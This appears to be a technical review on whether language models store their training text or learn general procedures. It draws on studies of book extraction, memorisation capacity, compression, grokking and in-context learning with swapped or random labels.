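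By the same calculation, GPT-3's weights could hold 630 billion bits, or 2.1 bits per training token, which is enough for about 70% of the training text if they stored nothing else. Counting bits therefore rules out that Llama 3.1 70B stored most of its training text, but not that GPT-3 did. Both calculations assume that an estimate from random strings and models of up to 1.5 billion weights also holds for English and for much larger models.

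### What models can recite

Researchers can also measure storage by trying to extract the training text from a model. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when the model is larger, when a passage is repeated more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. The amount reproduced rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of each quantity.

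Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked at individual books instead of averages. They chose 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers have used for training, and tested 14 models whose weights are public. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each step, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. By comparison, 50 unfamiliar tokens at 3 bits each would have a probability of about 10<sup>−45</sup>.

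Two checks suggest that the method doesn't count good guesses as memorized text. In books that came out in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. In one of these books, the most predictable of about 62,000 other passages had a probability of about 10<sup>−16</sup>. The second check used Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. From a book in Books3, it could reproduce only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

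The results vary widely between books. The table shows how much of two novels each model reproduces in 50-token pieces, at two probability levels.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
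| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The literal-table claim is close to true of Llama 3.1 70B for the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given only the first few words, the model generated almost the entire book. But it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages that Cooper and colleagues drew at random from Books3. Both results are consistent with the model's capacity. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which good compression reduces to about 190,000 bits, less than a millionth of the capacity of 70 billion weights. The model therefore has room for many famous books in full, but not for most of its training text.

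Exact matching misses some of what a model has stored. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts passages that come out with up to five edits. One passage of *The Great Gatsby* had no chance of appearing word for word, but an 86% chance of appearing with up to five edits. The model seems to have stored this passage with a mistake in it, whereas a strict lookup table would return it as written. The extraction rate for the novel also rose sharply with model size, from 1.2% in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to 20.9% in the 70-billion-weight version.

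Commercial chatbots have also memorized long passages, despite being trained to be useful assistants. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports unbroken near-verbatim stretches of 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3 and 821 from GPT-4.1. The models also produced text that isn't in the novel, often reusing its plot elements, themes and character names. A lookup table of the novel couldn't have produced that text.

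### How far token counts reproduce a model's predictions

Recitation explains only a small part of a model's output, but stored counts of short strings could explain more. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a 160-million-weight transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. He then tried to reproduce the model's predictions from counts in the training text.

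His rules use up to seven tokens of context. A rule may keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. For a story that had reached "Roxy loved to", the model's top prediction was "play", though the story's actual next word was "climb". A rule that replaced "Roxy" with a wildcard and counted what followed "loved to" also predicted "play". On new stories, the best of 378 such rules agreed with the model's top token 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure for choosing the best rule. On Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

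These percentages overstate how much of the model the counts explain, because Nguyen picked the best rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction. A single fixed rule, which looks up the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed with the model only 56.7% of the time. Choosing afterwards how many of the most recent tokens to use raised agreement to 65.6%. Also allowing rules that drop tokens from the middle raised it to 71.1%, and adding wildcards raised it to 78.0%. So more than 20 of the 78 points come from having more rules and choosing among them after seeing the prediction. Nguyen accepts that his rules describe the predictions without explaining them, since they don't tell us in advance which rule will match. Most of the model's computation might go into choosing the rule.

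His model also had unusually high capacity relative to the size of its training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 1.2 bits for each of the 480 million training tokens. Its loss on new stories was about 1.6 bits per token, so it had room for roughly three quarters of the training text. Llama 3.1 70B can store only about one bit for every 60 training tokens, so the high agreement may not hold for models like Llama.

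How the model changed during training is more informative. Its predictions first came to resemble those of rules with short contexts. They then moved away from rules that used four tokens or fewer, while continuing to approach those that used six or seven. A model that ended up as a table of short contexts would have stayed near the short rules. Nguyen thinks the best current models go well beyond such rules. His example is writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request, which takes a grasp of language that word-by-word matching lacks.

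When a language model predicts like an n-gram table, the counts can come from the prompt instead of the training text. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gave transformers samples from artificial languages, each defined by a small automaton, and measured how far their predictions were from several alternatives, on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). Large transformers' predictions were closer to those of a 3-gram model that counted only the prompt (0.21) than to the language's true probabilities (0.36). If a model compiles its counts while reading the prompt, what it stored during training is a way of counting. This supports the procedure claim, though the procedure is crude.

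### Compression with the model's own size counted

Compression makes it possible to charge a model for what it stores. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits the model and then the data, which the model has compressed. The total length in bits is

$$L=\ell(\text{model})+\sum_t-\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

A lookup table that contains a 1 GB file can predict the file perfectly, so the second term, the number of bits needed to encode the file given the model, is zero. But the table itself takes up 1 GB, so the total is no smaller than the original file. A model reduces the total only if it takes fewer bits to describe than its predictions save.

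Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, applied this test to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. They fed it 1 GB each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla's training data was mainly text, so the images and speech were new kinds of data for it. The table compares its results with those of the general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2, which received each file whole, and of the image compressor PNG and the audio compressor FLAC. All figures are percentages of the original size.

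| Data | gzip | LZMA2 | PNG or FLAC | Chinchilla 70B | Chinchilla 70B with its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.3 | 23.0 | | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |
| Images | 70.7 | 57.9 | 58.5 (PNG) | 48.0 | 14,048.0 |
| Speech | 36.4 | 29.9 | 30.9 (FLAC) | 21.0 | 14,021.0 |

The abstract of the same paper gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The 2026 review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* uses the figures in the detailed results, 48.0% and 21.0%. Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures.

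The last column is so large because each weight takes two bytes, which makes 140 GB of weights for 1 GB of data. Even perfect prediction couldn't save more than that 1 GB. On images, Chinchilla saves 10.5 percentage points compared with PNG, so it would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of similar images before the savings equaled the size of its weights. If someone could pack the weights into the 32 GB that the capacity estimate suggests, about 300 GB of images would be enough. Ordinary compression shrinks weights far less than that. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip and LZMA2 on the weights of a smaller transformer, the files shrank by only about a tenth.

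Meta's and DeepMind's models have fixed weights, and Chinchilla's can hardly contain the test images if its training data was text. Its 48.0% compression rate, which doesn't count the weights, is therefore evidence against the literal-table claim regardless of their size. It is also some evidence against the smoothing claim, because a stored paragraph doesn't help predict the brightness of the next pixel. Delétang and colleagues concede that some images or audio may have been on websites in encoded form, but they think this unlikely. They argue instead that the model adapts to patterns in the piece it is reading, and its compression does improve as it reads further.

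Counting the weights matters when comparing Chinchilla with Solomonoff induction, which gives longer hypotheses a lower prior probability. As a program, Chinchilla is about 1.1 trillion bits long, so its prior probability on an ordinary reference machine could be as low as 2 to the power of minus 1.1 trillion. Solomonoff induction wouldn't favour such a program on 1 GB of images, since gzip does better once program length is included. The sender can avoid transmitting the weights by sending the short training script instead and counting the model's losses while it learns from the data. Delétang and colleagues note that this works better for large networks, but both sender and receiver would have to repeat the training.

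In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested whether much smaller transformers could beat standard compressors when the compressed size includes the model's weights. They trained models with up to about 20 million weights on 165 GB of text, images, audio or mixtures of these, then tested each model on 1 GB of data from sources it hadn't seen. Their best result on audio was 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC, and they also beat the standard compressors on text and images. By the capacity estimate, 20 million weights can hold about 9 MB, and the training data was 18,000 times larger. A model like this can't be relying on much stored data, and what it has learned about audio must be general enough to work on recordings from a new source.

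The success doesn't extend to new kinds of data. A small model trained only on text failed to beat the standard compressors on images or audio. Training on several kinds of data gave good results on all of them, but training on one kind did little to help with another. A model trained on 33 GB of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 GB of text and 82.5 GB of other data. The smallest models in the study by Delétang and colleagues were even more specialised. One with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the images.

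So text models begin to compress images and sound somewhere between 20 million and a billion weights. The two studies can't show that size alone is responsible, because the large models also learned from far more varied text. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues limit their conclusion to the sizes and data they tested, and the 2026 review treats where the threshold lies as an open question.

### Answers that were not in the training data

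The tests so far measure averages over a lot of data. A more direct test is to hold back some answers and find out how a model produces them. The best-understood example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A clock with 113 hours has 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The numbers were arbitrary tokens, so the input didn't indicate that 5 comes just before 6.

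At first it learned the training pairs and failed on nearly all the others, just as a lookup table would. After much more training on the same pairs, it got nearly all the others right as well. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was computing. It converts each number into a position on a circle, which it represents by a sine and a cosine, and combines the two positions with the school formula

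$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and its counterpart for sines. It then gives every possible answer c a score that behaves like

$$\sum_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

For the right answer, a + b − c is either zero or a full turn of the clock, so every cosine is 1 and the score is at its maximum. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network adds the cosines for several values of k, which widens the gap between the two scores.

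The network switched from the table to a procedure even though it had plenty of room for the table. Storing all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, and a network with over 200,000 weights can hold more than 700,000 bits by the capacity estimate. Running out of room therefore can't be the only reason networks start to generalise. In this case, training penalised large weights, which favours a compact rule over thousands of separate answers.

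Chess is a much harder test. According to the 2026 review, Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict the judgements of Stockfish 16, a strong chess engine. The training data covered about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million games. The model played well and solved difficult puzzles without searching ahead. Most of the test positions and all of the puzzles were absent from the training data.

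The capacity estimate supports the view that the model isn't relying on recall. The largest model could store just under a billion bits, or about 1.8 bits per training position. That is enough to sort each position into one of three or four grades, leaving no capacity for unseen ones. But the result is weaker evidence against the smoothing claim. Positions that differ by a single pawn often have similar values, so a model could get far by blending the values of similar positions. Performance on difficult puzzles is harder to explain this way, since moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a loss. The model was also weaker than Stockfish, which is consistent with a good but imperfect approximation of Stockfish's search.

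Studies of what happens inside such networks give more direct evidence. The review cites work on Leela Chess Zero, another chess network, whose middle layers represent positions that could arise several moves later. It also describes Othello-GPT, a GPT model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers edited this representation, which an n-gram table of recent moves would lack, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

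Experimenters can test everyday skills in a similar way by keeping the steps of a familiar task but changing a rule, so that the usual answer becomes wrong. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base nine, where a carry is worth nine instead of ten. A model that relies on stored sums will tend to answer 81. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on ordinary and altered versions of eleven tasks. The models did better on the altered versions than stored answers would allow, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. Neither pure storage nor a fully general procedure predicts both results. Part of the drop may reflect less practice, since people who know how to add in base nine also make more mistakes in it than in base ten. The size of the drop was measured on models that are now three years old.

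### The claim that transformers mainly interpolate

The essay *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* makes the most detailed case for the smoothing claim. It argues that deep networks reduce their inputs to fewer dimensions and then draw something like straight lines between nearby training examples. This works locally but can't find a global trend. Suppose a network made of straight pieces learns y = x² from examples with x between 0 and 10. Beyond 10, it continues along its last piece, which has a slope of about 20. At x = 20 it predicts about 300 instead of 400, and more examples between 0 and 10 won't correct the error.

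This limitation applies when x enters the network as a quantity. A language model receives the examples as text, and it can write down the formula and apply it to 20. Its output at each step may still depend on smooth functions inside the network, but the formula it has written isn't restricted to the range of the examples. The model may make mistakes when it carries out the steps for much longer numbers.

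The essay also uses "interpolation" more loosely, describing GPT-2's continuation of Allen Ginsberg's poem about Moloch as possible interpolation among Moloch-like sentences. In this sense, almost any sentence lies between others, so no output could count against the claim. In the strict sense, however, if each string of twenty coin tosses is a corner of a twenty-dimensional cube, no corner lies between any of the others. Every new string then counts as extrapolation, even for a system that only copies the answer stored with the nearest string. Testing the claim requires specifying which examples the model blends and how their similarity is measured.

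In the modular addition experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the network had to learn the circular arrangement in which the numbers are neighbours, and it then computed the sum exactly. A defender of the lookup-table view could call this interpolation, because the held-out pairs were scattered among the training pairs. That would abandon the interesting part of the claim, which was that such systems don't find the underlying rule.

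The essay treats grokking as an exception and gives reasons to think it is rare. Grokking requires that the network can carry out the rule with simple operations and that training finds the right weights. In one experiment, a small image-processing network could have represented the rules of Conway's Game of Life exactly, but failed to learn them from over a million examples. To learn the rules, it needed many more weights than are required to represent them. The essay also points out that infinitely many functions fit any dataset, so training is unlikely to arrive at the true one.

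The last argument depends on training having no useful bias among those functions. The simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured in random networks suggests that training does have one, although it helps only if the true rule has a short description. The Game of Life result is harder to dismiss because it shows that training may not find a procedure that the network can represent, and that extra weights can help training find a rule even when the rule is small.

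Some of the essay's other evidence is out of date. GPT-3 scored 35% on conceptual physics questions for which guessing gives 25%, and later models have scored far higher. The higher scores don't refute the smoothing claim by themselves, because newer models were also trained on more physics problems. The essay gives more useful evidence on copying, estimating that large language models copy about 1% of their unprompted text word for word from the training data. The literal-table claim can explain the copied text, and the dispute between smoothing and procedures is about the rest.

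## Testing whether a model learns from its prompt

A lookup table filled during training can't get better at a task while it is in use, but a Bayesian mixture can, because every observation changes the weights of its hypotheses. If a language model improves at a task as it reads examples, while its own weights stay fixed, it is in this respect more like Solomonoff induction than like a lookup table. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning.

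The topic became prominent in 2020, when OpenAI tested GPT-3 with only a description of a task (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as its context could hold, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On three-digit addition, GPT-3 got 34.2% of the sums right with the description alone, 65.5% with one example and 80.4% with many. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have looked up most of the answers. But these results don't show whether GPT-3 learned something about adding from the examples or whether the examples only made it clear that it should add.

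### Recognising a task and learning a new one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt, then performs it using knowledge from training. In task learning, the model infers a new rule from how the inputs and labels are paired.

Changing the labels in a prompt can show whether a model learns from the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains four short film reviews, each followed by a label, and the model has to label a fifth.

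| Review | Ordinary label | Swapped label | Meaningless label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | positive | negative | foo |
| Dull, and an hour too long | negative | positive | bar |
| The best cast of the year | positive | negative | foo |
| I left before the end | negative | positive | bar |
| Warm, funny and beautifully acted | ? | ? | ? |

With ordinary labels, a model will label a positive text "positive" whether it recognises the task or learns it. With swapped labels, a model that only recognises sentiment analysis still answers "positive", while one that learns from the pairs answers "negative". With meaningless labels, recognition gives no reason to prefer "foo" to "bar", so only a model that learns from the pairs can do better than guessing. Experimenters have to choose these labels carefully, because even "0" turned out to be slightly associated with "negative".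 Another version assigns the labels at random, so the pairs contain no information about the rule. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) uses it to measure recognition alone.

For a Bayesian mixture, recognising a rule and learning one differ only in degree. Solomonoff induction starts with every computable hypothesis and never invents one, so everything it learns is recognition from an infinite list. The comparison therefore depends on how much information about the rule the model has to get from the prompt. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones needs only one bit to label the fifth review "foo", namely which label goes with which kind of review, so a mixture of two hypotheses could do it. Success on a task that requires more information from the prompt is better evidence that the model has a wide range of hypotheses.

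### Random labels and the choice of score

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known test with random labels. The test covered six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and up to 26 datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on text classification and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions. Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.

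Min and colleagues say their results suggest that language models don't learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means capturing how inputs correspond to labels. They accept that a model learns in a broader sense when it adapts to the format and kind of text in the prompt.

Their result is weaker evidence against learning than it looks, because an ideal learner could produce it too. For example, an ideal learner might mix two hypotheses about the reviews. The first, with a prior of 99%, is that the labels match the sentiment 95% of the time. The second, with a prior of 1%, is that the labels are coin tosses. After 16 random labels, 8 of which happen to match, almost all the weight moves to the second hypothesis, and the probability of the matching label for the next review drops from about 95% to 50.01%. The learner has learned that the labels are unrelated to the sentiment, but the matching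 label is still slightly more probable, so a test that scores only the top answer shows no change. Log loss on a matching label does show the change, rising from under 0.1 bits to 1 bit.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found this pattern in real models. They repeated the experiment with models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families on nine tasks, and scored the models' probabilities as well as their answers. Random labels worsened the predictions of the largest model, Llama 2 70B, on all nine tasks. On sentences from film reviews, its average log likelihood fell by 0.51, or about 0.7 bits per label if the logarithms are natural. Accuracy often changed much less, especially in the Falcon models. The damage also grew with the number of examples, which Min and colleagues had mostly kept at 16. Their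 own results included one large exception, a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on financial news.

### Labels that contradict training

Swapped labels are a harder test, since the model has to act against an association it learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested five families of models with 16 examples of each class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the swapped examples should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when all the example labels were swapped, so it mostly followed the prompt. The GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, a version with further training on instructions, never fell clearly below guessing. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the ordinary labels,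 Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM. The further training seems to have improved its use of the examples while strengthening its associations with ordinary label words even more.

Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they learned in training. Kossen and colleagues dispute this, because smaller models in their tests also predicted swapped labels better than chance. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models gave the swapped label about 52% of the time on two sets of film reviews, close to chance, so the examples had cancelled the old association without reversing it. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports the ability to override training in Mamba models, which aren't transformers, though attention-based models gained most from additional examples.

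Kossen and colleagues found that even when models followed swapped labels, the models' confidence levelled off lower than it did with ordinary labels. Explicitly telling the models that the labels were swapped helped at first but didn't close the gap. Kossen and colleagues call the effect of training permanent, which goes a little beyond their data, because the models' contexts were full before the researchers could try more examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also reports that a model needed substantially more examples to swap sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

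An ideal mixture would update faster. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one against swapping, and gives each label a 95% chance of following the rule in force. Each swapped example multiplies the odds in favour of swapping by 19, so five examples multiply them by about 2.5 million. A strong prior can explain a slow start, but not why the model's confidence stops rising after dozens of consistent examples.

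Kossen and colleagues also mixed equal numbers of ordinary and swapped examples in the same prompt and varied their order. The models tended to follow the examples nearest the question. An ideal learner that assumed a single fixed rule would ignore the order. But favoring the nearest examples is less clearly a fault when predicting ordinary text, where the topic or speaker can change at any point.

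Their most convincing test required models to learn more than one bit of information from the prompt. They asked models to identify who had written each message in a private conversation between two of the paper's authors. The messages had never been public, so no model could have learned either person's style in training. Every Llama 2 model did better than guessing, and so did all the others except one small Falcon model. The models may already have known how writing styles differ in general, but they had to learn the differences between these two people from the examples in the prompt.

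Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, give a simpler case. After the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a language model answers 12, because the examples add one to every sum. They say this refutes the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots" that only produce the most likely next token, since the most likely token after "8 + 3 =" is 11. This argument works against a table that reads only the last few tokens, but not against next-token prediction in general, because 12 may well be the most likely token given the whole prompt. They think the prompt selects which knowledge from training the model extrapolates from. That fits this example well, since the model already knows addition and needs only a few bits to learn the change.

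### Looking things up in the context

Experiments on labels don't explain how a network with fixed weights can use new pairs at all. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one of the simplest mechanisms, the induction head, in 2022. An attention head is a part of a transformer that lets the calculation at one position fetch information from earlier positions. An induction head completes the pattern A B … A with B. Suppose a story contains the invented surname Veltor, which the model reads as two tokens, "Vel" and "tor". When "Vel" appears a second time, the network can complete the name as follows:

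1. In an early layer, another head has already copied to each position the identity of the token just before it. The position of "tor" therefore carries the information "preceded by Vel".
2. At the second "Vel", the induction head, which is in a later layer, searches the earlier positions for that information.
3. It finds the position of "tor", copies the token found there, and so raises the probability that "tor" comes next.

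This is a lookup table that maps each token to the token that followed it. But the network fills the table as it reads, so the lookup works even for a name that never occurred in training. The weights contain the procedure for building and searching the table.

Olsson and colleagues also found heads that match similar tokens instead of identical ones. Given labelled reviews, such a head could copy the label of the most similar one. This would be enough to pass many tests with meaningless labels, and it fits the smoothing claim, except that the stored examples are in the prompt. During training, induction heads appeared at about the same time as models suddenly got better at using context to predict. The evidence that the heads caused this improvement was strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*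 (2025) identifies separate heads for recognition and for learning, and disables them to see what changes.

### Fitting a line in the context

A transformer can also learn to produce a number that isn't in the prompt, which copying can't do. In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on prompts that each used a new random linear function of 20 variables. Each prompt showed some inputs with their outputs and ended with an input whose output the model had to predict. The model became about as accurate as least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function. With 40 examples, its error was below 0.001, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

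A table of the functions from training couldn't match this. The model saw at most 32 million of them. Even if it had stored them all and always picked the best one, its error would have been about 0.2, because 32 million points are spread very thinly in 20 dimensions.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed how attention could do this kind of fitting by gradient descent, the method that also trains networks. Suppose the rule has the form y = w · x, and begin with w = 0. The squared error on the N examples in the prompt falls fastest if w moves in the direction of the average of y<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>. One step of size η therefore gives

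$$w_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,x_i,$$

and the prediction for a new input x<sub>q</sub> is

$$\hat y=w_1\cdot x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

A simplified attention layer can calculate this sum directly. It compares the new input with each earlier input, then adds up the earlier outputs, weighted by those comparisons. Each further layer can carry out another step.

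For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and the step size is 0.2. The first step gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3. The next two steps give w = 1.5 and w = 1.75, with predictions of 4.5 and 5.25, and further steps approach the right answer, 6. A head that copies the output of the nearest example would output 4, and no average of 2 and 4 can reach 6. The first step alone is only a weighted sum of stored outputs, but repeating it recovers the rule y = 2x.

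Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found that trained transformers can imitate different methods for fitting a line. With noisy data, the transformers' predictions came close to the Bayesian optimum. Transformers with less capacity behaved more like simpler methods such as gradient descent.

These transformers were all small and were trained only on such problems. A network trained to do regression on millions of functions may well learn regression, but this doesn't show that a network trained on web pages does the same when someone types number pairs into a chat window. The gradient-descent construction also omits one of attention's usual steps and proves only that suitable weights exist. Kossen and colleagues complain that the case for general learning algorithms inside real language models had been largely theoretical. Testing the claim requires giving a large language model rules that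 it can't simply recognise.

### A large test on artificial tasks

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, did this on a large scale, with nine tasks and about 1.9 million predictions from each of four models. The test starts from a definition of learning based on Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" framework. A learner f sees examples drawn from some distribution P. It has learned the task if, for every other distribution Q over the same inputs, a dataset E drawn from Q satisfies

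$$\Pr[\mathrm{error}(f,E)\le\varepsilon]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where ε is the error we are willing to accept and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. Learning from a prompt can satisfy this definition in principle, since nothing in it requires the learner to change its weights. Whether language models do satisfy it is then a matter for experiment.

The experiment has several controls against memorisation and lucky wording. Small automata generated all the data, mostly as strings of arbitrary symbols. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most about 95%. Some prompts had clear instructions, some had none, and some had random words in place of instructions ("word salad"). Prompts contained from 0 to 100 examples. Each task had five test sets, one from the same distribution as the examples and four progressively further from it.

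The table gives accuracy in percent. The first results column covers the best prompt, averaged over the models that could complete it. The second covers the best single model. The third covers the best of three conventional learners (decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network), where de Wynter tested them.

| Task | Models' average | Best model | Conventional learner |
|---|---|---|---|
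| Does a string contain abcabb? | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Does a path visit every point of a network once? | 89 | 93 | |
| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Does a string have an even number of zeros? | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Do these moves join two parts of a maze path? | 77 | 83 | |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Do these moves solve a maze? | 63 | 70 | |
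| Is one string the reverse of another? | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16 | 20 | |

As the number of examples grew, accuracy rose and the models became more alike. Accuracy was usually best at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people often assume is enough. With enough examples, prompts with word-salad instructions did about as well as prompts with real ones. This is hard to explain if the models recognized the task from the instructions, and it suggests that they got much of what they needed from the examples.

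De Wynter nevertheless concludes that learning from a prompt is a weak form of learning, with a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks. One reason is that closely related tasks gave very different results. Searching for abcabb and checking a maze solution both count as simple tasks in the theory of automata, but the models' averages on them were 31 points apart. The models also did better on the search for abcabb, which needs an automaton with seven states, than on counting zeros, which needs only two. So the size of the smallest machine that follows a rule doesn't by itself determine how easy the rule is for these models.

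The other reason is that accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples. It fell most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. If the reported slopes are per test set, accuracy with those prompts fell by about 1.4 points from each test set to the next, or about 6 points in total, compared with 0.4 points per test set for prompts that contained only examples. A 6-point fall is modest, but the averages include many prompts on which the models did badly from the start, and these may hide larger falls.

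The definition is also very demanding. It requires success on every distribution, whereas Valiant's original framework tests a learner only on the one that supplied its examples. De Wynter nevertheless presents the change as a rewording. The conventional learners also got worse on distant test sets on every task but one. Solomonoff induction doesn't guarantee success on every distribution either, because its bound limits the total error over a whole sequence, not the error on unfamiliar inputs after a given number of examples.

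Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, and with two examples and no instructions the models scored between 9% and 22% on five yes-or-no tasks, far below guessing. Part of the later improvement must therefore have come from learning the answer format, as Min and colleagues would have predicted. The models averaged lower than the conventional learners on three of the five tasks, but this doesn't show that they learn less from the same data, because the conventional learners could draw on 2,000 training items and the prompts held at most 100. The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5, all released in 2023 or 2024. De Wynter excluded models with built-in reasoning and expects them to do better, but still to struggle with complex tasks and with test sets that differ greatly from the examples.

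### Whether training favours simple rules

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, offer a reason to expect good learning from a few examples. Their argument uses prequential coding, in which sender and receiver train the same learner on the data as it arrives, so that nobody has to send the finished model. The total length in bits is

$$L=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}-\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(d_{i+1}),$$

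where θ<sub>i</sub> is what the learner has inferred from the first i items. A learner that finds the rule early pays little for the rest of the data, and simple rules are usually the ones that a few items can reveal. This sum is also the log loss of a sequence model over the same data. Training a model to predict the next item across many datasets is therefore training it to find, quickly, rules that fit and are no more complicated than they need to be.

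To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained two transformers with the same design, one to predict new items and the other to reproduce items already in its context. With long contexts they did equally well, but with short ones the transformer trained to predict new items made much better predictions. When both fit a curve to 15 noisy points, the curve from the transformer trained to reproduce items followed the noise.

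The argument supports a resemblance to Solomonoff induction, but "simple" here means easy for a learner with that training. A complete code would also have to include the learner and its weights, so the theory doesn't show that a large model's guess about one short prompt is simple in any absolute sense. It also gives no guarantee for tasks unlike those in training.

GPT-4 did badly when Elmoznino and colleagues tested it on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The hidden code had eight digits, each from 1 to 6. The examples were random guesses, each labeled with how many digits were right in both value and position, and how many were right in value. There are 1,679,616 possible codes, so identifying one takes less than 21 bits, and a short program could check them all against the examples. The researchers explained the game to GPT-4, showed it examples, and measured the probabilities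 it gave to the result of a new guess. It did worse than small transformers trained on Mastermind, and even worse than a rule that ignored the guesses and gave each result a probability equal to its frequency so far. GPT-4 had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the test measured only what it can infer in a single pass.

### Random sequences and sudden changes

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 models on patterns that take only a few bits to describe. The researchers gave the models a list of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and calculated the probability that a model's next six flips would continue the pattern, as only three of the 64 possible sequences do. With a short list, the predictions looked random. With a longer one, some versions of GPT-3.5 switched quite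 suddenly to continuing the pattern with near certainty. The models also switched suddenly between answers when asked whether a sequence came from a random process.

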